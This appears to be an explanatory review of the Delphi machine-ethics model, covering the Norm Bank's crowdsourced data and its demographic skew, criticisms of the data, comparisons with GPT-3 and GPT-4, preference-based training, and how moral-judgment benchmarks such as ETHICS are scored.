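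The low alpha suggests that the annotators could not reliably distinguish the more widely shared rules from the less widely shared ones. The agreement ratings that Delphi's makers left out might therefore not have helped much in finding eccentric rules. The low alpha does not mean that the annotators disagreed wildly about right and wrong, because they were estimating other people's opinions, and alpha can be close to zero even if most of the answers fall into the same one or two options.

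### Whose judgments the Norm Bank contains

Only 137 workers took part in the Social Chemistry tasks, which supplied most of the Norm Bank, after what Forbes and colleagues call an extensive qualification process. On average, each worker accounted for more than 2,000 rules and, after conversion, more than 10,000 of Delphi's examples, so one careless or dishonest worker could affect thousands of labels.

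These workers were 55% women, 89% white and 7% Black. About 44% had a bachelor's degree, and another 36% had attended college or earned an associate's degree. Almost two thirds had no children, and 94% had lived in the United States for at least ten years. The workers for Social Bias Frames were 82% white. Those for Moral Stories were 77% white, and 98.5% were in the United States. ETHICS and Scruples did not report such figures. In the journal version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues describe the Norm Bank's judgments as coming mainly from "educated, white crowdworkers in the US".

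Delphi's knowledge of other countries' manners is accordingly patchy. It labels greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, which Jiang and colleagues count as correct. With so few workers outside the United States, much of this knowledge probably comes from pretraining. But Delphi also labels the kiss as "okay" in Qatar, which they count as an error. It labels eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka as "it's normal", although many people there consider it unclean. In such cases, the model seems to give the American answer regardless of the country named. A user who doesn't know the local custom can't tell these answers from the correct ones.

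A few examples can't show how large the problem is. Jiang and colleagues cite a measured comparison, *NLPositionality* (2023) by Santy, Liang and colleagues, and report that Delphi's verdicts agree less with the views of people in non-English-speaking countries.

General-purpose language models also match some groups' moral judgments more closely than others'. Galarnyk and colleagues gave 11 models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama, the 400 rules that had 50 annotators each. They compared each model's estimates of public agreement with the most common answer in different groups of annotators. Nine models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two to people aged 30 to 39. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and had no children. The results for income were less consistent, with eight models closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000 a year and three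 closest to those earning under $30,000. Only 100 people annotated these rules, so some of the groups must have been small, and one or two people can easily change the most common answer in a small group. All the annotators lived in the United States, so the comparison doesn't cover other countries.

### Objections to the data

Talat and colleagues object that many of the judgments in the Norm Bank are not moral judgments. Delphi outputs "you shouldn't" for drinking coffee while pregnant, a question of health, and for drinking coffee as a Mormon, a question of religious rules. It calls cleaning a toilet with a national flag "indefensible", which they regard as a political position. The question "should I do my homework?" is ambiguous because it can be about what the person wants, what would help them reach a goal or what the rules require. Talat and colleagues consider only the last of these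 a possible ethical question.

Jiang and colleagues argue for including manners because no coherent line separates them from morals, but this argument doesn't extend to medical advice. They could have removed some of that advice by using Social Chemistry's labels, which marked whether each rule concerned morality, social norms or some other kind of advice. Workers added these labels so that researchers could separate moral rules from tips such as eating when hungry. Jiang and colleagues do not list this field among those they used either. The negative class therefore covers unhealthy, impolite and cruel actions, and only the text answer can distinguish them.

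Another objection is that a short text leaves out most of what people would know about a real situation. Talat and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper. Jiang and colleagues' templates partly address this by adding a situation and sometimes an intention, but the text is still only a sentence or two long, and nobody can ask a follow-up question.

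Talat and colleagues also doubt that anyone could determine what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. The Norm Bank does not represent what hostile users type. When Jiang and colleagues examined queries from the public demo, they found that the Norm Bank had too little about social justice and trade-offs such as "mass genocide for greater good".

In their preprint, Talat and colleagues make a further objection that the 2022 version omits. They counted 16 uses of the word "diverse" in the first Delphi paper and asked whether it meant that the workers held different moral views, that they came from different backgrounds, or that the examples covered many topics. They found no evidence about the workers' views and no analysis of the examples, and they saw signs that the workers were mostly white and North American. They accepted that the examples were diverse in a weak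 sense, because five projects had collected them for different purposes.

Later versions of the Delphi paper partly address this by adding an analysis of topics, which range from plagiarism in a computer science class to Christmas music in November. They also add a table of the workers' demographics, which largely confirms what Talat and colleagues suspected. Jiang and colleagues now accept that the judgments come from a limited part of the population and call for data from around the world. The demographic figures don't measure the workers' moral views, so the diversity of those views remains unproven.

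Talat and colleagues also argue that conflicting judgments are welcome in a survey but are a defect in a system that gives one answer to each question. Jiang and colleagues reply that reflective equilibrium also starts from conflicting judgments, but they concede that Delphi doesn't resolve the conflicts that way. Its training has no step for assessing which of two workers had the better reasons.

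### Keeping disagreement in the data

Researchers can store every worker's answer instead of taking a vote. Jiang and colleagues did this when they collected new labels for Delphi+, a later version of Delphi. At least three workers checked Delphi's answer to each new query, and if they disagreed, the training data included the same query several times with different labels. The workers saw Delphi's answer first and changed it only if they considered it incorrect, so they probably agreed more often than they would have if they had answered from scratch.

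It also helps to know who gave each answer. A 60–40 split could reflect individual differences or a conflict between two generations, and a developer might want to treat these differently. The public version of Social Chemistry does not include the workers' demographics, so Galarnyk and colleagues had to get them from its creators. Their analysis reduced each group's answers to the most common one, which they acknowledge overlooks disagreement within the groups.

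Researchers now use the term "pluralistic value alignment" for work on AI systems that represent a wider range of values. Jiang and colleagues point to this work as the way to address the Norm Bank's narrowness, citing *Value Kaleidoscope* (2024) by Sorensen and colleagues as one example.

Preserving every disagreement could make toxic output more likely. If 5% of workers approve of insulting immigrants, a model that samples its answers in the same proportion would give that toxic verdict one time in 20. Taking the majority vote of three workers would reduce the share of approving labels to about 0.7%, but it would also remove much of the reasonable dissent on other questions.

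Jiang and colleagues accept that any large dataset has to exclude some views. Their extreme example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which prohibits slavery and so excludes the views of people who support slavery. Developers who want to keep disagreement about eating meat but not about slavery have to make that choice themselves, because the number of people on each side does not determine which disagreements are legitimate.

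## What fine-tuning on crowdsourced judgments adds

Fine-tuning on the Norm Bank took about three days and turned a model that answered common-sense questions into Delphi, which outputs moral verdicts. Delphi matched crowdworkers' judgments far more often than GPT-3 or GPT-4 did. But those models differed from Delphi in several ways, so we can't tell from the scores alone how much of Delphi's advantage came from the crowdsourced judgments.

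### Training Delphi

Delphi's two predecessors, T5-11B and the common-sense model UNICORN, handle every task by turning one piece of text into another. Jiang and colleagues kept this format when they fine-tuned UNICORN on about 1.39 million Norm Bank examples to make Delphi. They held back another 142,000 examples to monitor training and 141,000 for a final test.

In each training example, the input is a query with a short marker for the type of task. The target output contains a class and a text answer, each between its own tags. For "running the blender at 5am", the target would be the negative class and "it's rude". Delphi generates the class in the same way as the text answer, and no separate component checks that the two agree.

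The common-sense step made little difference. When Jiang and colleagues skipped UNICORN and trained T5-11B directly on the Norm Bank, the share of situations it correctly classed as bad or not bad fell from 93.5% to 93.3%, and its score on statements stayed at 98.0%. T5 presumably learned most of the necessary everyday facts from web text or from the Norm Bank itself.

### Delphi against GPT-3 and GPT-4

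The main comparison is now of historical interest because OpenAI has long since replaced both GPT-3 (released in 2020) and GPT-4 (2023). Some versions of GPT-3 received a few labelled Norm Bank examples in the prompt before the query, which shows a model what kind of answer to give without changing its weights.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | Agreement with crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 0 | 92.8% |
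| GPT-3 | 0 | 60.2% |
| GPT-3 | 3 | 75.2% |
| GPT-3 | 30 | 82.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 79.4% |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 79.5% |

GPT-3's 60.2% without examples is not quite comparable with its other scores. Crowdworkers rated the text answers from Delphi and from GPT-3 with examples. For GPT-3 without examples, which wrote no answers, the researchers attached a description of each class to the query and chose the version to which GPT-3 assigned the highest probability. The 60.2% is the average of its scores for situations (52.3%) and statements (68.1%). Always choosing the more common class would have scored 66.1% on the situations.

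On the same automatic measure, Delphi averages 95.8% and GPT-3 with 30 examples averages 75.6%. The mismatch in the published figures therefore exaggerates how much the examples helped GPT-3, but it doesn't explain Delphi's lead.

Jiang and colleagues concluded in their preprint that GPT-3 had learned very little about human morality from its default training. The journal version makes the more cautious claim that general training and alignment are not enough on their own for a model to fully predict people's moral judgments.

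### How much data, and what kind

To find out how much data the training needs, Jiang and colleagues used T5-large, a much smaller version of T5 with about 770 million weights. It reached 86.9% accuracy with 0.1% of the training data, or roughly 1,400 examples, and 93.2% with all the data. A thousandfold increase in data cut the errors roughly in half, from 13.1% to 6.8%. These scores were computed automatically, so they can't be compared with the 92.8% that Delphi got from human raters.

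The 1,400 short examples probably taught T5-large mainly which kind of answer to give, and the model drew on web text for the rest, since so few examples seem unlikely to teach a model most of what it needs to judge right and wrong. The other 1.39 million examples still mattered, because they would prevent about 63,000 errors per million queries like those in the test.

The kind of training example also affected performance. Jiang and colleagues picked out bare actions such as "speaking", which contain no words like "if", "while" or "after" that usually add context. These made up about 7% of the training data, or some 97,000 examples. T5-large reached 87.1% when trained on them, but 89.7% when trained on a random 1% of the Norm Bank, a set seven times smaller that included cases like "speaking loudly in a library".

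Part of this gain may only reflect a closer match with the test, since most Norm Bank queries contain added context. The gain is still relevant to misuse, because a model trained only on bare actions has no examples of how one part of a sentence affects the judgment of another and is poorly prepared for a query like "performing genocide if it creates jobs".

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the models' verdicts respond to context. They wrote 259 situations, starting from a simple action and changing the context step by step. Delphi and GPT-3 both gave negative verdicts on mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi's verdict changed when the person lived in the middle of nowhere. GPT-3 tended to repeat its default verdict as the context grew more complicated, and it labeled exploding a nuclear bomb to save your child "good".

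Delphi got 88.7% of these situations right, compared with 72.6% for GPT-3 with 30 examples and 75.4% for GPT-3 with only three. Even the smaller gap, 13.3 points, is far too large to be due to chance across 259 situations. When added context changed people's judgments, Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction, but they matched the size of the change in only 74.5% of cases. *Agentic Large Language Models* also describes Delphi as more robust to small changes of context than the models in the original ETHICS study.

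These situations are better evidence than the main test because they did not come from the Norm Bank. But they have the same form as many of its examples, a short action with a clause attached, and the people who built Delphi wrote them.

### What else could explain the gap

Delphi had a large advantage over GPT-3 that had nothing to do with morality, because its training and test examples came from the same datasets, the same small group of crowdworkers and the same templates. Delphi had been trained on more than a million examples of how these workers used phrases like "it's okay" and what they counted as bad, and GPT-3 did not have this training. A model could lose a point for treating drinking soy milk with an allergy as a medical question rather than a moral one, even if its moral judgment was no worse.

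Such conventions seem to affect the scores. GPT-3 scored 82.8% with 30 examples, while GPT-4 scored 79.5% without any. GPT-4 was much the stronger model, and 30 short labels can't convey much about ethics. If the two scores are comparable, then GPT-4 did worse partly because it lacked information about the test.

Delphi's lead over GPT-3 can't be due to size, because GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, about 16 times as many. But the two models learned from different web text, and only Delphi was fine-tuned for the task. A fine-tuned model usually beats a prompted one on data like its training data, whatever the subject. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are even worse examples of what models learn from web text alone, because OpenAI also trained both on human ratings of their answers.

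The comparison therefore supports only the conclusion that training on many judgments from a particular group helps a great deal in predicting that group's judgments. A different test would be needed to show whether such training also improves a model's verdicts on other kinds of question.

### Starting from the same model

Jiang and colleagues ran fairer tests in which Delphi, UNICORN and T5-11B all learned a new task from the same few examples. Delphi is UNICORN with further training, and UNICORN is T5-11B with further training, so all three have the same pretraining text and number of weights.

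One task was to detect hate speech in two datasets. For DynaHate, people wrote or edited posts in four rounds, trying to fool an automatic detector, so the later rounds are harder. Latent Hatred contains tweets from hate groups and their followers, and many of these tweets express prejudice indirectly. Each model learned from 100 examples from each round of DynaHate, or from 100 examples of Latent Hatred.

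| Training examples | Test | Delphi | UNICORN | T5-11B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DynaHate, round 1 | DynaHate, round 1 | 86.3 | 86.9 | 86.7 |
| DynaHate, round 1 | DynaHate, rounds 2–4 | 67.6 | 62.3 | 56.1 |
| DynaHate, all rounds | DynaHate, all rounds | 82.3 | 78.7 | 79.1 |
| Latent Hatred | Latent Hatred | 71.0 | 66.5 | 67.1 |
| DynaHate, round 1 | Latent Hatred | 69.4 | 68.5 | 68.0 |

The DynaHate tests use F1, which penalises both missed hate speech and false alarms, and the Latent Hatred tests use the percentage of correct answers. The journal version gives Delphi's relative gains over the better of the other two models as 4.05%, 5.81%, 8.51% and 1.31%. These correspond to 3.2, 3.9, 5.3 and 0.9 points.

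Delphi had no advantage on posts like those it had just learned from in round 1, but it had a clear advantage on the harder rounds that followed. Moral training would ideally have this effect, because hate speech keeps changing and a detector soon meets posts unlike its training examples. However, the advantage nearly disappeared when the models trained on DynaHate were tested on a different dataset, and the preprint marks no significant difference there.

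The gains may also simply reflect Delphi's earlier training on the Norm Bank's social media posts, a task close to hate-speech detection. Jiang and colleagues could have checked this by training a version of Delphi without those posts.

The second set of tests used ETHICS, which has separate tasks for several moral theories. Again, each model learned from 100 examples per task.

| ETHICS task | Delphi | UNICORN | T5-11B |
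|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 55.6% | 47.6% | 33.9% |
| Deontology (duties) | 49.6% | 24.7% | 16.9% |
| Virtue | 29.5% | 20.1% | 1.6% |
| Utilitarianism | 84.9% | 80.3% | 82.8% |
| Commonsense morality | 81.0% | 72.8% | 69.9% |

The Norm Bank contains short scenarios from the commonsense morality part of ETHICS, so gains on that part may partly reflect overlap with the training data. Deontology is a better test because its items look quite different from Norm Bank queries, and it shows the largest gain. In one item, somebody asks "Aren't you supposed to be preparing for the meeting?" and the model must decide whether not being in the mood is a reasonable excuse.

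The doubling from 24.7% to 49.6% overstates the improvement. Deontology questions come in groups of four similar cases, and a model scores only if it gets all four right. If errors were independent, a model that was right on 71% of single cases would score about 25%, and one that was right on 84% would score about 50%. The gain is still substantial, and it is the best evidence in the Delphi papers that training on moral labels teaches a model more than how to do well on its own test.

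Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to guide GPT-2 in writing short stories. GPT-2 generated five candidates for each sentence in turn, and the researchers kept the one with the best moral score from Delphi. Human raters gave the stories 64.2 for their effects on the characters, compared with 51.0 when a classifier of positive and negative tone chose the sentences, though the difference was not significant for loyalty and sanctity. Delphi's scores evidently reflect more than how pleasant the words are. There had been a worry that BERT's moral direction measured only pleasantness.

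### Human labels against the model's own

If labels mostly bring out what a model has already learned from web text, the model's own labels might work as well as people's. Alizadeh and colleagues tested this with four newer open models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. They searched for coherent labels by starting with a few random ones and repeatedly revising them to make each easy to predict from the others, without contradictions between any two.

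On 2,024 Norm Bank statements, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice", the smaller Llama base model did barely better than guessing, and the larger one scored about 75%. The chat versions of both scored roughly 8 points higher. The models' own labels agreed with the crowdworkers' at least 81% of the time in all four cases. Fine-tuning on the models' own labels worked slightly better than fine-tuning on human labels for every model except the smaller Llama.

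This fits the finding that 0.1% of the Norm Bank was enough for T5-large to reach most of the performance it had with the full dataset. But Alizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned chat versions of the models on the human labels and base versions on the self-generated labels, so the labels were not the only difference between the two kinds of fine-tuning.

The method also works less well for some kinds of moral questions. On the utilitarian part of ETHICS, which asks which of two situations is more pleasant, self-generated labels from the smaller Llama and from Mistral were right only about 60% of the time, while Mistral's reached 96% accuracy on commonsense morality. Human labels are presumably most useful on subjects where the base model is least accurate.

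Crowdsourced judgments do better on a test of bias, which uses 8,094 statements that a particular group has a particular human right, for example that poor people have the right to own property. The average error rate was 12.0% for the four base models, 9.9% for the chat models and 4.1% for the self-generated labels. Delphi's was 1.3% on the same kind of statement. Delphi is older than all of these models, so its moral training probably explains part of its lower error rate, though it had also been trained far more on agreeing or disagreeing with short moral claims.

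### What a matched experiment would hold fixed

To isolate the effect of crowdsourced judgments, researchers would train four copies of one base model for the same number of steps. Three would train on the same queries in the same format. The first would learn the crowdworkers' labels, the second would learn the model's own labels, and the third would learn to sort the queries by something irrelevant, such as whether they take place indoors, to measure how much practice with the format helps. The fourth copy would train on more unlabelled web text about the same topics, to test the claim that labels work better than text.

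All versions of a rule would have to go in either the training data or the test data, not both. Otherwise, a model could learn the answer to "change plans if there's a good reason" and then get credit for answering "can I change plans if there's a good reason?". People who had written none of the training data would write the final test. It would include hostile queries, because a model can improve on questions about roommates and weddings while still approving of genocide that creates jobs.

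Zeng and Mai (2026) met one of these conditions in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*. They trained the same small base model, Qwen3-1.7B, on mixtures of general instructions and moral data from ETHICS, Social Chemistry and UniMoral. The moral share ranged from 0% to 100%. They asked each model whether it agreed with a value and which of two actions it would choose, and scored how consistent the two answers were.

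The score was 0.8485 without moral data, 0.8521 with 10% moral data and 0.8378 with 70%. The model trained only on moral data could not be scored because it did not produce answers in the required format. Zeng and Mai ran each setting once, so the gain of 0.0036 at 10% could easily be chance, and they call their results preliminary. The score also measures consistency rather than good values, so a model that endorsed cruelty and then chose the cruel action would score well.

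### From verdicts to preferences and principles

Developers of today's assistants mostly use people's judgments differently. According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), the dominant method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers start with a pretrained model and usually fine-tune it first on good examples of instructions and responses. As *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) describes, people then compare responses to the same prompt and mark which is better, for instance more helpful or less harmful.

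These comparisons train a second model, the reward model, to give each response a score r. The usual formula for the probability that a person prefers response A to response B is:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. Then the assistant generates many responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Direct preference optimization, a newer variant, skips the reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs.

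A preference rating contains less explicit moral information than a Norm Bank label. It records that a rater preferred one whole response to another, perhaps because it was kinder, more accurate or just better written. But it can reward behavior that a bank of short verdicts can't, such as asking for missing details, explaining both sides of a dilemma or declining to help. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes one attempt to separate these qualities by making helpfulness and harmlessness distinct training goals.

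Raters' shared prejudices can still affect the result, and *Alignment as Jurisprudence* stresses how much power raters have over an assistant's behaviour. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, developed an alternative called Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles. The model criticises and revises its own responses using these principles, then compares pairs of responses to produce preference data. Relying on written principles brings back some of the top-down approach that Delphi's makers had avoided.

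*Beyond Preferences* (2026) used this method to train a base version of Mistral 7B on two different sets of principles. The researchers read the models' responses to 100 hostile prompts themselves because many of the prompts were too toxic to show to crowdworkers. The same concern limits how many judgments anyone can responsibly collect about the queries that matter most for misuse.

Assistants trained in these newer ways do well on simple moral questions without special moral fine-tuning. *ProMoral-Bench* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 answered 94.6% of its ETHICS questions correctly without examples in the prompt, and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 93.7%. Adding examples raised these scores by only 0.6 and 0.2 points, whereas GPT-3's performance on the Norm Bank had depended heavily on them. ETHICS has been public since 2020, so the models' training data may have included some of the answers.

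Alizadeh and colleagues tried combining the two approaches by using the Norm Bank to train reward models. One learned from human labels and the other from about 199,000 labels that came from the model itself. The second was right 71.3% to 75.4% of the time, close to the first. An assistant trained with it won 71.7% of comparisons against one trained with the human-label version. A win rate depends on who or what picks the winner, so it is weaker evidence than agreement with held-out judgments.

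Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* that datasets such as ETHICS and the Norm Bank are poorly suited to reward-based training because a single verdict contains so little information. They instead used MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas for which experts have written weighted criteria. A response's reward is the weighted share of desirable criteria it meets minus the weighted share of undesirable criteria it meets.

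The best training method Zhang and colleagues tried raised the average reward on everyday dilemmas from 0.37 to 0.67 for a Qwen model and from 0.44 to 0.69 for a Llama model. A small language model scored the answers during training. It agreed with GPT-5, which normally scores MoReBench, on 87% of everyday dilemmas but only 69% of questions about moral theories. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to give answers that the small model scores higher than GPT-5 would. Zhang and colleagues did not train a model on crowdworkers' verdicts for comparison, so their argument against such data is based on the form of the labels rather than on a test.

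## How moral verdicts are scored

Any accuracy figure for a machine-ethics model depends on a rule for deciding when a verdict is correct. Delphi's makers used several rules, and each misses some kinds of error.

### Delphi's scoring rules

Jiang and colleagues scored Delphi's judgments of situations by comparing the class it assigned (positive, discretionary or negative) with the one in the Norm Bank. They also calculated a more lenient score that merges positive with discretionary, because the line between a good action and an optional one is often unclear. Delphi's score of 93.5% for situations uses the merged classes.

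Suppose a model gives these four verdicts:

| Query | Crowdworker's label | Model's class | With three classes | With merged classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visiting a sick friend | Positive | Positive | Right | Right |
| Cutting off contact with my parents | Discretionary | Positive | Wrong | Right |
| Giving up a bus seat | Positive | Discretionary | Wrong | Right |
| Reading a partner's private messages | Negative | Discretionary | Wrong | Wrong |

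Merging the classes raises the score from 25% to 75%. The crowdworker judged that cutting off the parents was up to the individual, but the model labeled it as good. The merged score counts that label as correct. This matters little for detecting toxic output, because approving of genocide is an error under both scoring rules. But someone who wants advice would care whether a model's answers encourage actions that are merely permissible.

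Text answers are harder to score because approval and disapproval can be worded in many ways. Jiang and colleagues sorted about 1,000 phrases, which cover about 98% of the text answers in the Norm Bank, into positive and negative. They checked whether Delphi's phrase was in the same category as the crowdworker's. A model that called murder "rude" would get full credit if the crowdworker had called it "wrong", since both words are negative.

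Human raters can catch such mistakes. For the 92.8% figure, three crowdworkers judged whether each of 1,000 text answers was plausible, and the majority decided. With a sample this size, chance could move the result about 1.6 percentage points either way. Plausibility is a lower standard than agreement. Someone who thinks eating meat is wrong might still accept "it's okay" as plausible, so two opposite answers to a disputed question could both pass.

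All of these scores weight every error equally. If one test query in 1,000 described an atrocity, a model that approved of every atrocity would lose only 0.1 percentage points. A model can therefore score high on Norm Bank queries and still give terrible verdicts on the rare queries that matter most for misuse.

### The ETHICS benchmark

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a test with more than 130,000 examples in five parts. Some of Delphi's training data came from ETHICS.

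| Part | What the model must decide | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim about what someone deserves, is reasonable | Red hair is no reason to reject a job applicant |
| Virtue | Whether a character trait fits someone's behavior | Returning excess change at once is "honest" |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse is reasonable, or whether a duty belongs to a role | "The dog was walked 30 minutes ago" is a good excuse for not walking it now |
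| Utilitarianism | Which of two situations is more pleasant | Eating a sour apple is better than eating a detergent pod |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator clearly did something wrong | "I broke into a building" counts as wrong |

The utilitarian part does not test whether a model can weigh one person's welfare against another's, though utilitarianism requires this. Workers ranked situations only by how pleasant they would be for the person in them. After fine-tuning, the model RoBERTa-large picked the more pleasant situation 79.5% of the time, but it also rated everyone on Earth dying above a severe car accident, and winning $100,000 above winning $101,000. The test did not reveal these errors because it covers only pairs that workers wrote and mostly agreed on.

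To keep the cases clear-cut, Hendrycks and colleagues had five more workers label each example in the justice, deontology and short commonsense morality sets, and kept the examples on which at least four agreed. The long commonsense cases came from Reddit and needed at least 100 votes with 95% agreement.

The rule for the paid workers is much looser than the one for Reddit. If 60% of people judge an act wrong, there is a 33.7% chance that at least four of five workers will label it "wrong" and an 8.7% chance that at least four will label it "not wrong". Such an act would pass the filter about 42% of the time, with the minority's label in about a fifth of those cases. But few acts this divisive should have reached the filter, because the researchers avoided asking workers about divisive topics.

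ETHICS also has a harder test set, the Hard Test, which the researchers designed to defeat models that rely on superficial cues. They trained two small language models on 80% of the candidate examples and tested them on the other 20%, then repeated this with different splits until they had tested every example. They put the examples with the largest average errors into the Hard Test.

BERT-large's accuracy on commonsense morality fell from 88.5% on the ordinary test to 51.1% on the Hard Test, about as good as guessing. GPT-3, given only a few examples in its prompt, fell from 73.3% to 66.0% and beat every fine-tuned model on the Hard Test. The two small models used to select the Hard Test's examples were simplified variants of BERT, so the test may be especially hard for models of that type. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a further round of label checks only for the ordinary test, so some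 Hard Test examples may also be hard because their labels are doubtful.

Average scores across the five parts are difficult to interpret because guessing scores 50% on two parts but only 6% to 8% on justice, virtue and deontology. Those three group their questions and give credit only if every answer in a group is correct. The best model in 2020 averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on the hard one.

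Models have improved greatly since then. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer the strongest models, both scored above 93% on the ETHICS questions in *ProMoral-Bench*. For comparison, when Hendrycks and colleagues had English-speaking workers in India relabel the short commonsense cases, the workers' majority votes matched 93.9% of the original labels. The two results may cover different parts of the benchmark, but they suggest that good models now match the labels about as well as another group of people does. ETHICS therefore has little room left to distinguish between good models.

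### Why disputed cases need their own score

The Norm Bank contains many questions on which people disagree. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* reports that an early version of Delphi's public demo answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby", while a later version answered "It's acceptable". In a 2021 Pew Research Center poll, 59% of Americans wanted abortion to be legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it to be illegal in all or most cases. These are opinions about the law, but they suggest that either answer would contradict the moral views of tens of millions of people. If the answers were scored against a majority label, one version of Delphi would be marked right and the other wrong, and the score would not show that people disagree.

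The label may also depend on who happened to vote. With three voters per case, a model that always gave the whole population's majority view would still lose points on about 35% of the cases that split people 60–40.

Reporting one overall score can therefore hide an important difference between models. Take a test with 900 unanimous cases and 100 that split people 60–40:

| Model | Errors on unanimous cases | Errors on disputed cases | Overall score |
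|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45 | 50 | 90.5% |
| B | 60 | 35 | 90.5% |

Model B makes 15 more errors that contradict everyone, and these are the errors most likely to be toxic. Its better result on the disputed cases only means that it sides with the majority more often. Separate scores for unanimous and disputed cases would show this. For the disputed cases, comparing the model's probabilities with the share of people who gave each answer would be even more informative. The Scruples paper, which introduced one of Delphi's source datasets, trained models to predict such shares.

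A model could also flag disputed cases instead of judging them. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 long Reddit cases on which voters split roughly evenly, and tested whether models were less certain about these than about clear cases. Given one case of each kind, BERT-large was less certain about the disputed one 58% of the time and RoBERTa-large 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. Today's models may do much better, but BERT-large's weakness could not be seen from its 88.5% accuracy on ordinary commonsense cases.

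### Testing Delphi with questionnaires

Accuracy also doesn't show whether a model's verdicts follow any general moral outlook. Kathleen Fraser, Svetlana Kiritchenko and Esma Balkır of Canada's National Research Council looked for one by adapting three questionnaires that psychologists use with people.

One questionnaire measures how much weight a person gives to autonomy (individual rights and freedoms), community and divinity (religion and purity). Another covers the five moral foundations, from care to sanctity. The last, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale, separates two ideas that utilitarians accept: impartial beneficence (counting everyone's welfare equally) and instrumental harm (harming some people for the greater good).

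People answer these questionnaires on six- or seven-point scales, but Delphi has only three classes, so the researchers turned each of the autonomy questionnaire's 44 statements into ten queries. Five tested whether Delphi judged the action right or wrong, and five whether it treated the consideration as relevant. Answers scored 1 for agreement, 0.5 for a neutral class and 0 for disagreement. On the moral foundations questionnaire, Delphi agreed with every concrete statement, so the researchers also tested whether it rejected milder opposing statements, such as "Sometimes I am not proud of my country's history."

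Delphi gave the most weight to autonomy, followed by divinity and community. Among the moral foundations, it scored highest on care and fairness and lowest on loyalty. It agreed with every item on impartial beneficence and none on instrumental harm. Fraser and colleagues conclude that its outlook resembles that of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, a group much like the crowdworkers.

The evidence linking Delphi's outlook to the crowdworkers' politics is indirect. None of the source datasets recorded the workers' politics, so Fraser and colleagues relied on surveys of Mechanical Turk workers in general. They also had no copy of Delphi without the moral training to compare it with, and the web text it was trained on could have produced a similar outlook.

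The researchers then used the questionnaire results to predict Delphi's verdicts on short stories from psychology experiments:

| Story | Predicted verdict | Delphi's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pulling a switch so that a streetcar kills one worker instead of five | Wrong | "It's ok" |
| Pushing a man off a bridge to stop the streetcar | Wrong | "It's not ok" |
| Eight other cases of sacrificing one person to save others | Wrong | Wrong in all eight |
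| Five disgusting acts that harm nobody, such as a family eating its dead dog | Not wrong | Wrong in all five |

Delphi also judged 11 of 16 breaches of convention "wrong", including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad, and put none in the discretionary class. People had rated such breaches 0.2 on average, on a scale of wrongness from 0 to 4. Fraser and colleagues suggest that Delphi may have associated "push him" with violence more strongly than "pull the switch". Sensitivity to violent or odd wording would also help explain its verdicts on the dog and the ketchup.

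Delphi's questionnaire answers were not always consistent. It scored 10 out of 10 for the idea that an action can never be wrong if it accords with the scriptures, but 3.5 for the same idea about religious traditions. The averages therefore describe a tendency across many queries and are a poor guide to its output for a particular one.

### Scoring the reasons

A model can reach the right verdict for a bad reason or for no reason. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) argue that existing tests focus too much on whether models match human judgments. *Beyond Ethical Alignment* (2025) also argues that crediting a model with moral reasoning requires examining that reasoning.

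In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) compare Delphi to a system that perfectly predicts people's answers to mathematical questions. Such a system would reproduce people's mistakes, so its perfect score would not be evidence of mathematical ability. They argue that predicting people's moral judgments is likewise not evidence that Delphi has moral ability.

Their own test had five tasks: picking out the morally relevant facts of a case, weighting them, explaining why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and identifying missing information. Six language models and 22 members of the public answered questions about 12 cases from published datasets. The researchers selected the best human response to each case, and 590 other people compared pairs of responses. A statistical model turned these comparisons into a score β for each language model, with the human responses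 at zero. The probability that an assessor prefers the language model's response to the human one is then:

P(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−β)

In a second experiment, the researchers used 12 unpublished cases with morally loaded words removed and irrelevant details added. They also recruited professional philosophers for comparison. The results for picking out the relevant facts were very different:

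| Model | Published cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.33 | No clear difference |
| o1 | +0.24 | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | +0.17 | −0.14 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +0.14 | −0.35 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | −0.21 |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |

These effects are modest. Assessors preferred GPT-4o's response about 58% of the time (a score of +0.33) and Claude's about 41% of the time (−0.35). In the second experiment, no model differed clearly from people in explaining why facts mattered or in reaching a conclusion. The philosophers did no better than the public on any task, possibly because ordinary assessors don't reward what philosophers are good at.

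The human responses also had an advantage in both experiments, because the researchers chose the best of several for each case but used each model's first response. The new cases differed from the published ones in several ways, so the experiments can't show which difference caused the models' decline.

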